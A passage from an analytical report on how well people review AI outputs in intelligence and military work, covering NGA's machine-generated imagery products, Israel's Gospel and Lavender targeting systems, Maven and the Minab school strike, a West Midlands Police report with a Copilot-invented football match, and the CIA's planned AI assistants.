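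The comparison does not show that one reviewer can now do the work of a hundred. It is between an exercise and a war, and it covers the whole process of choosing and assigning targets, much of which used to consist of moving data between systems by hand. Neither account gives the number of images each person checked or the number of errors that got through. The 20 people counted also do not include those who labelled the training images.

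Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group (2024) about a smaller saving in work closer to ordinary analysis. When a reporter asked about Gaza, he mentioned a product that once took about 600 staff hours and now took about 200. He credited better record-keeping as well as computer vision, and did not say how much of the 200 hours went to checking.

Full review looks impractical because NGA was receiving millions of detections a day by May 2025. Checking two million at 30 seconds each would take nearly 17,000 hours, a full day's work for about 2,080 people, or one in eight of NGA's staff. Many detections must show the same parked aircraft day after day, and analysts may accept those in batches. CSIS writes that analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the software's labels and that Maven Smart System makes this quick. At such volumes they can hardly inspect every label, so for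 most of them they are on the loop, able to check any label they choose.

### Products that no person has touched

Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reported Whitworth's remarks at a conference in June 2025. He said NGA had begun to put a standard frame with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around certain products. He said readers at the highest levels of government were receiving them, and suggested that no other American intelligence agency routinely used such a label.

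The frame includes a grid that shows whether a machine analysed the image, sent out the product, or both. Software fills in the grid from each product's details. The grid gives recipients more information than a general notice that AI was involved, which is roughly what the duty to inform them requires. The distinction also matters because Whitworth called the products "100 percent machine-generated", although the grid allows for an image that a person analysed and software only distributed. NGA declined to publish the frame or its full wording.

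Suppose a policymaker receives a picture of the northern port with boxes round three missile boats and a barge. The grid shows that a machine analysed the picture, so she knows that no analyst has looked at the boxes. Two other boats have no box because they scored below the detector's threshold of 0.6. Nothing in Whitworth's description suggests that she would be told this threshold, the detector's record on this type of boat, or whether its training pictures included harbours in winter. A more useful label would give tested error rates, such as "in similar harbours this detector found 60 per cent of boats, and a quarter of its boxes were wrong". She could then decide how much weight to put on the picture.

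Whitworth's reason for the label was that commanders, the defence secretary and the president could assess the product and "possibly ask additional questions". That moves the first human check from an imagery analyst to the reader. These readers have little time, and may have neither the training to recognise a missile boat from above nor the original image at full resolution. They will probably either trust the picture or ask NGA to have someone look at it, in which case an analyst still does the work, but later and while a senior official waits. This is also inefficient, because an analyst could check the four boxes in two minutes, whereas 50 readers spending two minutes each would take 100 minutes in total and do it less well.

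There are still good reasons to send some products unchecked. A warning that arrives within minutes may be more useful than a verified one that arrives after the boats have left, and readers who know the warning is unchecked can wait for confirmation before acting. Many pictures would otherwise never be looked at. The danger is automation bias. Readers who have received a hundred correct products may ignore the label on the next one.

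Whitworth said that a person may still need to double-check the model in situations such as targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. Yet he regularly uses those three terms to summarise NGA's entire mission. Either the products that no person touches fall outside the agency's main work, or NGA has decided that some warnings and navigation notices do not need a human check. His public remarks do not make clear which is true.

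### The people behind the detectors

When nobody reviews a product, its accuracy depends on the labelling and testing that people did earlier. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. If a labeller mistakes a decoy for a missile boat, the algorithm may repeat the mistake wherever similar decoys appear.

NGA's best labellers would be analysts who have studied imagery for decades. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that when someone asked whether the agency should encourage staff who were uncomfortable with AI to retire early, he quickly rejected the idea because he needed those people to teach the models. He also relies on them to notice when an adversary has tried to corrupt the training data.

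These analysts already have a full day's work, which includes recording what they see in a standard form. Labelling in a format the model can use is a separate task, which Whitworth called "an additional tax on their time". If he asked them to spend 15 per cent of their week on it, or about six hours, they would ask which warning work to drop.

NGA therefore decided to buy labels. Defense Daily's *NGA Releases RFP For $708 Million Data Labeling Effort* reports that the agency sought a single contractor for seven years under a programme called Sequoia, its largest request for labelling so far. The planned value averages about $100 million a year. Whitworth hopes labelling will one day be part of analysts' ordinary work, so that NGA need not pay for it separately, but he would not predict when. Until then, the contractor's labelling work offsets some of the labour that detectors save in review.

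The agency also buys detections made by vendors. In June 2025 Maxar announced a contract to find aircraft, ships, vehicles and railcars in satellite images and deliver the results within hours, with another company helping to validate the models (Taylor, 2025, *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*). An NGA analyst who doubts a detection may need the vendor's help to find out how the detector was trained and where it tends to fail.

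NGA announced an accreditation pilot in August 2024 to set a common standard for models. Whitworth told reporters that summer that the number of models was growing significantly and that NGA would expect its systems to use accredited ones. He described four levels of accreditation to the Council on Foreign Relations. The first covers documentation, the training regimen and the qualifications of the people involved, and the second covers the data used to build the model. At the third level, examiners compare the model's outputs with its inputs, which should reveal detection errors. Whitworth did not expect to reach the fourth for some time. By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one of which Maven used.

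A reviewer could use a model's accreditation, particularly at the third level, to judge how much to trust it. NGA also runs a course on responsible AI for developers and users, which covers risk assessment and the law of armed conflict and ends with a pledge to use AI responsibly. The agency was giving existing staff new AI training in June 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *Want to join NGA?*). Practice on pictures with known errors would probably be more useful to someone checking a model's boxes, and it would also let NGA measure how often its reviewers catch errors.

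## Target lists produced with AI, and review in seconds

An analyst who proposes a target for a strike is making an intelligence judgment, for example that a building holds weapons or that a man belongs to an armed group. The judgment needs the same kind of evidence as one in a written report, but a commander may act on it within hours, before anyone has time to correct it.

The best-known case of AI speeding up such judgments comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The war began after militants led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. One Israeli intelligence officer told journalists that he spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say in response that their analysts must examine every target independently.

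### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Two Israeli systems are at issue. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures, while Lavender deals with people.

The Gospel became widely known in November 2023 through *'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The investigation drew on official statements and interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. In one statement, the IDF said the Gospel helped it produce targets "at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that the military at times used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 a day during an 11-day operation in 2021.

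A team that produces 50 targets a year has about a week for each. The same team producing 100 in an eight-hour day would have less than five minutes for each. The actual drop in time per target was probably smaller, because Kochavi's targeting unit had hundreds of staff and software did much of the searching. But one member of the unit told +972 that staff had no time to examine targets in depth and felt judged by how many they produced. A former intelligence officer said a person looked at every target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

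By 10 November 2023 the IDF had struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, or more than 400 a day. The IDF said the Gospel, its AI targeting system, had helped to reduce civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

### What officers said about Lavender

For +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war described the second system, Lavender. They said it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers had trained it on data about known members, and it looked for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, recommends a system of this kind without naming it. His examples of incriminating characteristics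 include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

In earlier wars, officers built a case against each person by confirming that he was a senior militant, finding his home and establishing when he was there. A legal adviser then signed off, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). This was manageable for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October the IDF decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank, but it did not know who most of the junior members were.

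About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and concluded that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking the raw intelligence or finding out why it had marked someone. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

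A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said he took 20 seconds to check whether a person was a man, which he could tell from a voice, and that he did dozens of these checks a day. He described himself as having "zero added value as a human". If the person was a man, officers could bomb his home once they had considered how many civilians the strike might kill.

B. also said that commanders shouted for more targets, and that on days when there were too few, officers lowered the threshold and attacked people with lower scores. A shortage of analysts at NGA would instead raise the threshold. He said that Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers when the IDF defined a Hamas operative more broadly.

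### The Israeli military's account

In an explanation of its procedures updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says it is "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. It says a trained and authorised analyst always identifies the target.

According to the IDF, the Gospel combines information from separate datasets and suggests structures for an analyst to look at more closely. The analyst must examine the sources behind the suggestion and any other relevant information, and decide whether the structure meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that conclusion. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after receiving legal, humanitarian and operational advice. Each strike requires its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

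The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says staff update the database regularly and verify its data, and that analysts cannot treat someone as a target merely because he appears in it. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It says the tools reduce errors by giving analysts easier access to relevant, current information.

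The process the IDF describes would give a reviewer much of what she needs. The IDF has not said how long analysts spend on a suggestion, how many they reject, or how often they are wrong.

### What is documented and what is disputed

Both sides agree that analysts used the two tools while looking for targets. Kochavi also gave his figures on the record, though he did so to show off the system's speed.

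The figures for Lavender rest on anonymous testimony. Four of the six officers gave the number 37,000, but only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds, and only for one kind of target. The Guardian's report does not independently confirm the figures, because it draws on the same six people's accounts, which +972 shared with it. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify them.

The officers also differ on timing. If the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, their sweeping use came after that. Yet an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. If he is right, the 20-second check may have preceded far fewer strikes than the size of the list suggests. Another source said that, a few weeks into the war, officers were entering everyone Lavender had marked into software that tracked when people came home.

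The IDF denies that it tries to predict who is a militant, but this is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, of which +972 obtained footage and slides. He described a system that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, with a threshold that officers set, and he stressed that people make the decisions. He did not name Lavender, but the lecture makes the officers' description of the software considerably more credible. It does not help establish how long they spent on each person.

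Both accounts could be largely accurate on that question, because the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe their practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on an international law blog, finds the accounts partly compatible and asks whether analysts vetted the targets after the machine's initial screening. The IDF could answer much of this from its own records, if they include how long each file was open, which sources the analyst read and what share of people the analyst rejected.

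### What a reviewer can check in 20 seconds

Reviewing 37,000 entries at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in less than three eight-hour days. If 10 per cent of the entries were wrong, 3,700 people on the list would not belong there.

These totals only illustrate the scale. B. said 37,000 was a peak and that the number changed constantly with the threshold. Nobody has reported what threshold the army used for its sample. Lowering the threshold would add people who resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate on the longest list was probably above 10 per cent.

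How many entries on a list are "wrong" depends partly on whom the army counts as a member, and estimates of the groups' membership do not settle that. Before the war, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. A list of 37,000 that was 90 per cent correct would contain 33,300 real militants, more than those estimates, though it also covered Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* later reported on a separate army database with 47,653 names from both groups, which the army confirmed exists.

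Twenty seconds is enough for an officer to hear whether a voice on the phone is a man's, but not to find out whether the phone has changed hands. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Lavender also marked people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and police officers whose communications resembled those of Hamas members, and they passed the check if they were men. To catch such errors, a reviewer would have to open the intercepts, see when the phone was last linked to the militant and look for other evidence about the man now using it.

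The proportion of wrong entries that were women is unknown. If it were one in ten, the check would remove 370 wrong entries and leave 3,330, so 206 hours of work would raise the accuracy of the list from 90 per cent to about 91.

A longer review may have been possible. At an hour per person, 300 staff working eight hours a day could have checked 37,000 names in about 15 days, though they had other work and an hour might not be enough to establish who someone was. One officer who defended the system said that junior militants, unlike senior commanders, did not justify an investigator's time. His explanation suggests that the check was short because of a decision about whose identity was worth confirming, as well as a shortage of people.

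B. gave a better defence, saying that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger could well make people worse at choosing targets, and nobody has published the error rate of the older, manual method, so we can't say that Lavender was less accurate. But people also chose the examples Lavender learned from. A source who worked with the data team said the team had included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. An analyst who read a man's file might notice that he was a civil servant, but checking only that he was male would not reveal this.

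### The five-part test under both accounts

| Part of the test | Officers' account, for suspected junior militants | IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | No figure published |
| Evidence | No duty to open the raw intelligence | The analyst must examine the sources behind a suggestion |
| Skill | Telling a man's voice from a woman's | A trained and authorised analyst |
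| Authority | Could reject women, but otherwise had to treat the result much like an order | The analyst identifies the target, an intelligence officer approves it and a commander decides on the strike |
| Measured detection | None; the sample measured Lavender's accuracy | No figure published |

According to the officers, the review meets none of the requirements. The IDF's rules provide for evidence, skill and authority, but outsiders have no figures for how long reviewers spend or how many errors they catch, so they cannot judge how well the rules work.

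*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that any such hurried review probably resulted from a mixture of automation bias, pressure for more targets, and fatigue. Pressure fits the officers' testimony best, because they describe superiors removing most of the checks after the sample gave good results. Even a rested and sceptical officer who followed that protocol would have approved the same men, so training officers to resist automation bias would have achieved little.

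RUSI also argues that even if the IDF's tools only find correlations in existing intelligence, as the IDF says, they still support decisions, and analysts need to understand how they work.

### American target lists in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American planners relied heavily on Maven Smart System. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that on the first day two American missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

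In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target, Military Times reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The Pentagon began a full investigation that month but had not released its findings by late September. Officials involved in the investigation told reporters anonymously that planners had too little time to finalise targets. They also blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the teams that protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI.

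The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst had recorded changes there in 2019, but in a separate system, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Some staff at US Central Command apparently expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for finding such faults and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, drawing on the same investigation, adds that Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. No one from the civilian-protection teams had reviewed the site.

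In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials blamed people for the strike. They thought the site probably came from a list that analysts had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike, but they had little reason to doubt the entry without comparing old and new satellite pictures. The officials thought AI could have caught the mistake.

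This is consistent with what the investigators said. People created the faulty entry, and some of those who should have caught it seem to have relied on software to do so, although its supplier had not promised that it would. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some. It could help a reviewer who has only minutes, if it can search records such as the 2019 note.

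Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. By his figures, planning time fell from at least 50 working hours per target to about five minutes, even if the one planner worked 12 hours every day. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and the five minutes may not have included establishing what each target was, since many had been on file for years. In Minab, however, someone needed to check the old file.

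## A police intelligence report with an invented football match

Outsiders can trace a much smaller error in England from one desk to the next, which they cannot yet do for the faulty entry behind the Minab strike. In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave officials in Birmingham an intelligence report about supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club due to play Aston Villa there on 6 November. The report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United, a London club, but Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had made the match up.

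The officials barred Maccabi's supporters from the Aston Villa game. MPs, the police inspectorate and the police conduct watchdog have since examined how the force reached its advice.

### Seven weeks from search to report

In a large British police operation, a gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander plans how to carry it out, and bronze commanders each run one part, such as intelligence. The force's chief constable gave MPs the following dates in a letter (Guildford, 2026). On 5 September 2025, the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK and emailed the result to the silver commander, who noted it in his plan. On 17 September, the intelligence manager presented it at the first gold meeting. A written report dated 23 October then included the match and dated it 9 November 2023.

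The report was for Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group, where the council, the police and other bodies advise on safety at sports grounds. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the head of the police inspectorate, found that the silver commander had prepared the report with approval from the most senior level of the force. The national football policing unit had reviewed the force's intelligence and decisions in a paper dated 21 October, but the force still included the invented match in its report two days later.

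Any of these people could have looked up West Ham's results in a minute. The JC's *Senior officers from the force made the admission to a parliamentary committee* reports that Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham had never played Maccabi.

Officers had also found nothing about Maccabi in the national database of football intelligence. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the national lead for football policing confirmed that the database held no record of the club playing in Britain. That did not disprove the match, because Maccabi had played in Britain before without any recorded incident. But a match in London against an Israeli club, a month after the attack of 7 October 2023, would surely have required a large police operation. West Midlands Police wanted to hear from forces that had handled Maccabi's supporters, so the obvious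 next step was to ring the Metropolitan Police in London, and one call would have exposed the error. According to Cooke, the force spoke only to police in the Netherlands, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024.

The force had a procedure for checking such material. Its officers told the Home Affairs Committee that information becomes intelligence only after someone has assessed it, and that staff try to corroborate each item. Cooke found that some of the report's material had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The silver commander may still have thought the information about the match was reliable because it came from the intelligence manager.

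The American sourcing rules in ICD 206 would have made the error harder to miss. The author would have had to write an endnote citing either a record of the match, which did not exist, or Copilot, which would have warned the reader.

### Three explanations in six weeks

On 1 December Guildford told MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search, according to Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026). On 6 January he said, "We do not use AI", and added that an officer had found the match through Google. Three days later he learned about Copilot, and on 12 January he wrote to apologise. Another interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination", the usual term for plausible but false output from a language model.

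The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that Guildford did not mislead MPs on purpose, because nobody had told him that Copilot had been used. But staff had disclosed this within the force by 6 January, and the committee criticised him for not finding out. It also saw evidence that the use was unauthorised. The silver commander and the gold group could approve or reject the claim, which resembles having a human in the loop, but they may not have known that they were reviewing AI output. Requiring people to check AI output does little if they don't know which material came from AI.

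AP's *UK government urges police official to quit* reports that Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, told Parliament on 14 January that Guildford "no longer has my confidence". He left his post later that month. In August the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, and that Guildford may have failed to ensure the report was properly scrutinised. It had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

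### Copilot's errors and the force's

The invented match probably did not cause the ban. The safety group decided to exclude Maccabi's supporters on 16 October, after oral briefings that did not mention the match. When the intelligence manager ran the search in September, the force was still planning to admit them, so probably no one was looking for a reason to keep them out.

The written report came eight days after the first decision, when the group met again following public criticism. The group's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" based on the report, so the errors could have influenced the decision to keep the ban. The IOPC says the report "underpinned" the ban, which fits the second decision better than the first.

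The force changed its mind about admitting the supporters mainly because of what it believed had happened in Amsterdam around the Ajax match. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, and the other seven concerned Amsterdam. For example, the force wrote that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown there by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The force reported several injured officers, but the Dutch had recorded one, who had hearing loss. It also reported "serious assaults" on Muslim taxi drivers, but the Dutch records contained one report of an assault on a driver.

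All seven errors made the disorder or Maccabi's supporters look worse. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment. He found no sign that antisemitism, political interference or malice had influenced individual officers.

Copilot produced the invented match, and the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some AI-generated material was already in a letter that the gold commander sent to the safety group on 10 October, six days before the ban. The committee did not identify the AI-generated claims. Copilot may therefore have influenced the ban more through the claims about Amsterdam than through the match.

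At least one of the errors seems to have been human. The force wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, which Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had deployed 1,200 in Amsterdam, and that they had mentioned 5,000 to the force when discussing a different match, in Paris.

Several of the other faults had nothing to do with AI. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police put his handwritten notes into an email and threw the notes away, so Cooke could not establish what the Dutch had said. The force did not consult local Jewish representatives until after it had recommended the ban. It had strong intelligence in early September that some local people planned to "arm themselves" against Maccabi's supporters, but the evidence it gave the safety group focused on the danger the supporters posed.

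According to Middle East Eye, a group of Jews critical of Israel complained that Birmingham's Muslims were not represented in Cooke's letter. This is a reason for some caution about his view of the force's consultation, but the corrections about Amsterdam rest on Dutch police accounts and official records.

The safety group's requests for better evidence seem to have led to worse evidence. Cooke found the first oral briefing, on 7 October, broadly accurate. The group's chair then asked for a clearer rationale and received the gold commander's letter, which contained errors. When he asked for a full written report, he received one with more errors. The force answered each request with more material that it had not properly checked. The committee found that the safety group did not challenge the evidence enough.

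### Why reviewing a synthesis can mean redoing it

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, the 2026 preprint on policing by Sam Relins and Daniel Birks, helps to explain why such errors are hard to catch. It starts with how officers divide the work with narrow tools. An officer who uses software to compare two faces does not have to repeat the comparison. She contributes something the software lacks, such as the knowledge that the man it picked out was in prison that day.

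A language model that writes an assessment is doing the officer's own job, so she has to know the right analysis to judge the draft. Either she already knows it and did not need the draft, or she has to work it out herself, which is the work the model was supposed to save her.

Relins and Birks argue that having the model explain its reasoning may not solve the problem, because such explanations often do not reflect what produced the answer. Weak reasoning in a colleague's draft may warn the officer that the conclusion is weak too, but she cannot rely on this with a model, which can argue just as fluently for a false conclusion as for a true one.

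Another option is to save careful review for high-stakes uses. Relins and Birks object that the stakes depend on where an output ends up, as the Copilot search shows. On 5 September, few people would have thought that asking when a football club last visited deserved much checking. But the answer reached a report about whether to exclude the club's supporters, and one officer told Cooke that the force had drawn its main media messages from that report.

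Relins and Birks recommend that police stop using general-purpose models in operations until there is enough evidence about how they behave in specific policing tasks. They also recommend choosing a narrow tool where one will do. A list of past fixtures would have answered the question about Maccabi's last visit.

### Errors that are cheap and costly to check

Their argument is strongest when checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it, but many factual claims take far less work to check. A reviewer who knows nothing about football can find out whether West Ham played Maccabi on a given day, because the claim is specific and someone else keeps a record of matches. Guildford said the report was eight or nine pages long. If it contained 60 such claims, each with a source, a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would finish in two hours. The original research would probably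 have taken much longer.

The times in this table are rough estimates for someone who did not write the report.

| Fault | What the reviewer needs | Time to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The match against West Ham | A list of West Ham's results | One minute |
| Maccabi supporters throwing people into a river | The official Dutch reports, which the force already had | Up to half an hour |
| 5,000 Dutch officers | A reply from police in Amsterdam | A few minutes' work, then perhaps a day's wait |
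| No inquiries to police outside the Netherlands | A list of the forces consulted | One minute, though it could take days to fill the gap |
| Too little about threats to the visitors | The force's own intelligence log | Hours, if she has not read it before |

The river claim takes longer to check than the match because the reviewer has to find and read the right passage, though she still does not need to work out her own account of the disorder. She has to use the right source, because if she checked the claim against the officer's email about his conversation with the Dutch, and the email contained the same mistake, she would approve the claim. She could not check his notes, because he had thrown them away.

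Relins and Birks make a stronger case about omissions and skewed emphasis. If someone had corrected all eight inaccuracies, the report could still have misled readers by including too little about the threat to Maccabi's supporters.

She can find some omissions with little effort if she knows what to ask. Asking "Who else has policed this club recently?" would have revealed that the force had spoken only to the Dutch. But a standard list of questions covers only the gaps someone has anticipated. To find the others, she would have to go through much of the underlying material herself.

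Reports written by people have the same problem. A manager who reviews an analyst's draft rarely repeats the research, so it would be unfair to demand a full repeat only when AI is involved. But the manager can usually assume that the analyst has read the sources and can answer questions about them. Nobody had read a source for the West Ham match, because there was none. When a model replaces the analyst's research, no analyst has read the sources, so the reviewer has to read at least some of them.

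Quick checks can also help a reviewer decide where to spend more time. An invented match is a good reason to distrust the rest of a report, and seven errors in the same direction suggest a slant. Finding no errors is less informative, because a draft can get every date and number right and still leave out the main threat. If models invent fewer facts, reviewers will find fewer of these warnings in drafts that are still incomplete or slanted.

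Software can look up some claims, and experiments can measure how often people look them up themselves. In Birmingham, nobody did the one-minute check in the seven weeks between the search and the report. Each person who received the claim may have assumed that someone before them had checked it. The force could have avoided this by naming one person to confirm each factual claim and record the source used.

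## The CIA's machine-written report and its planned AI assistants

The CIA is bringing AI into analysis deliberately, whereas West Midlands Police had no plan for using Copilot and its chief constable did not know that staff had used it. On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in Washington that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expected all of the agency's analytic platforms to have AI assistants within a couple of years.

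Ellis was speaking at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. More than 700 people attended, according to SCSP's *AI+ Intelligence*.

### What Ellis announced

Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, including translation and the processing of large datasets. The agency is experimenting widely, but Ellis did not say how many of the projects analysts now rely on.

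He called the planned assistants "coworkers" and said they would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the analytic standards, help with triage and flag trends. Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), a blog post that appears to reproduce Politico's article on the speech, adds that the assistants would test conclusions.

Ellis promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and that people would make the key decisions. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) describes humans as still "looped into the process". But drafting a key judgment, one of the main conclusions of an assessment, means deciding what the evidence shows. If the assistant does that first, the analyst's role may shrink to accepting or changing its answer.

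Ellis expects a larger change within a decade, when officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a technologist's admiring account of the speech, describes this as a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The phrase is the technologist's, but it fits a plan meant to increase the speed and scale of the work.

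### What outsiders know about the first report

Accounts of the speech differ on how much of the first report AI wrote. Defense One wrote that the CIA had used AI to generate it. Politico called it fully autonomous, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) also said that no humans wrote it. But the host's summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls the report "AI-assisted", which could describe a document that an analyst wrote with a little help from AI.

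A model probably wrote most or all of the text, but a person may still have chosen the subject, picked the sources and read the report before it went out.

It is also unclear whether the report was finished intelligence. Legal Tech Monitor attributes it to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs spies, but no other account of the speech confirms this. That directorate's reports usually pass on what a source said without assessing what it means. If the attribution is right, the model may have only put an officer's notes into a standard form, which is much easier to check than a judgment about a navy's plans.

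The CIA has not disclosed the report's subject, who received it, whether anyone reviewed it before release, or how the agency judged its quality. It may have records of some of this, because the Biden administration's 2024 framework was still in force when Ellis spoke and required labelling and testing in some such cases.

One good report would be weak evidence of a model's reliability. A model that got one report in five badly wrong would have an 80 per cent chance of getting the first one right. Even 20 sound reports in a row would not prove a model reliable, because one that failed one time in seven would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing them. A better test would give the same material to an analyst and a model and have reviewers count the errors in both reports without knowing which was which.

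### What a reviewer must check in each task

The assistants would do several different jobs, and some are much easier to check than others.

Drafting key judgments is the hardest task to review. Suppose the analyst watching the northern port gives the assistant her evidence, and it returns the sentence "The navy will very likely base missile boats at the northern port by June." She must decide whether one official's account and one satellite picture justify "very likely", which means a chance of at least 80 per cent. She can't tell from the prose, which would read just as smoothly with "likely". If she had written down her own estimate of 65 per cent before seeing the draft, she would know to ask why the two differed. She must also look for judgments the assistant left out, since a busy official may read only the key judgments at the front of the report.

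Editing is safer because software can mark every change, but some small changes still matter. An edit meant to avoid repetition might replace the second "probably" in a paragraph with "very likely", which raises the bottom of the likelihood range from 55 per cent to 80 per cent. "The official said the boats would arrive in June" might become "The boats will arrive in June", which turns a source's claim into the agency's own. A reviewer can find such changes in a few minutes if she looks for words about likelihood, sources and dates. If the assistant rewrites whole paragraphs, she has to compare the two versions sentence by sentence.

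When the assistant tests a conclusion, it returns objections and rival explanations. The navy might have lengthened the pier for a ferry, for cargo ships, or to mislead anyone watching. The reviewer needs to ask what evidence would distinguish each explanation from the original one. A ferry would need a vehicle ramp, for example, while missile boats would need missile storage. She also needs to consider explanations the assistant didn't suggest. An analyst who has dismissed ten weak alternatives may feel surer of her conclusion even though the correct explanation was an eleventh that wasn't on the list.

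The age of the evidence can also distort such a test. Amy McAuliffe, a visiting professor at the University of Notre Dame, warned at a University of Virginia conference that AI models are dominated by "rapidity and recency bias", according to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026). If the navy has lengthened a pier every few years without moving any boats, three weeks of alarming reports mean less than they seem to, so the reviewer has to check that the assistant had the older reports and gave them due weight.

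A machine is well suited to checking some of the analytic standards, such as whether a source has an endnote or whether a sentence mixes confidence with likelihood. It is harder to check whether the analyst weighed the alternatives fairly or used all the available sources, and a draft can pass the formal checks but still fail on these points.

Political neutrality is harder still. In February, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 finished products retracted or substantially revised. The agency said they fell short of the analytic standards and were not independent of political considerations. The president's intelligence advisory board had picked them out of hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed. If the findings are sound, human reviewers had let all 19 through. But people disagree about what counts as bias,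 and here the president's advisers and appointees decided. If the agency's leaders built their view of bias into an assistant, it would shape every draft before a colleague could disagree. Reviewers would need to see both the assistant's warnings and the instructions behind them.

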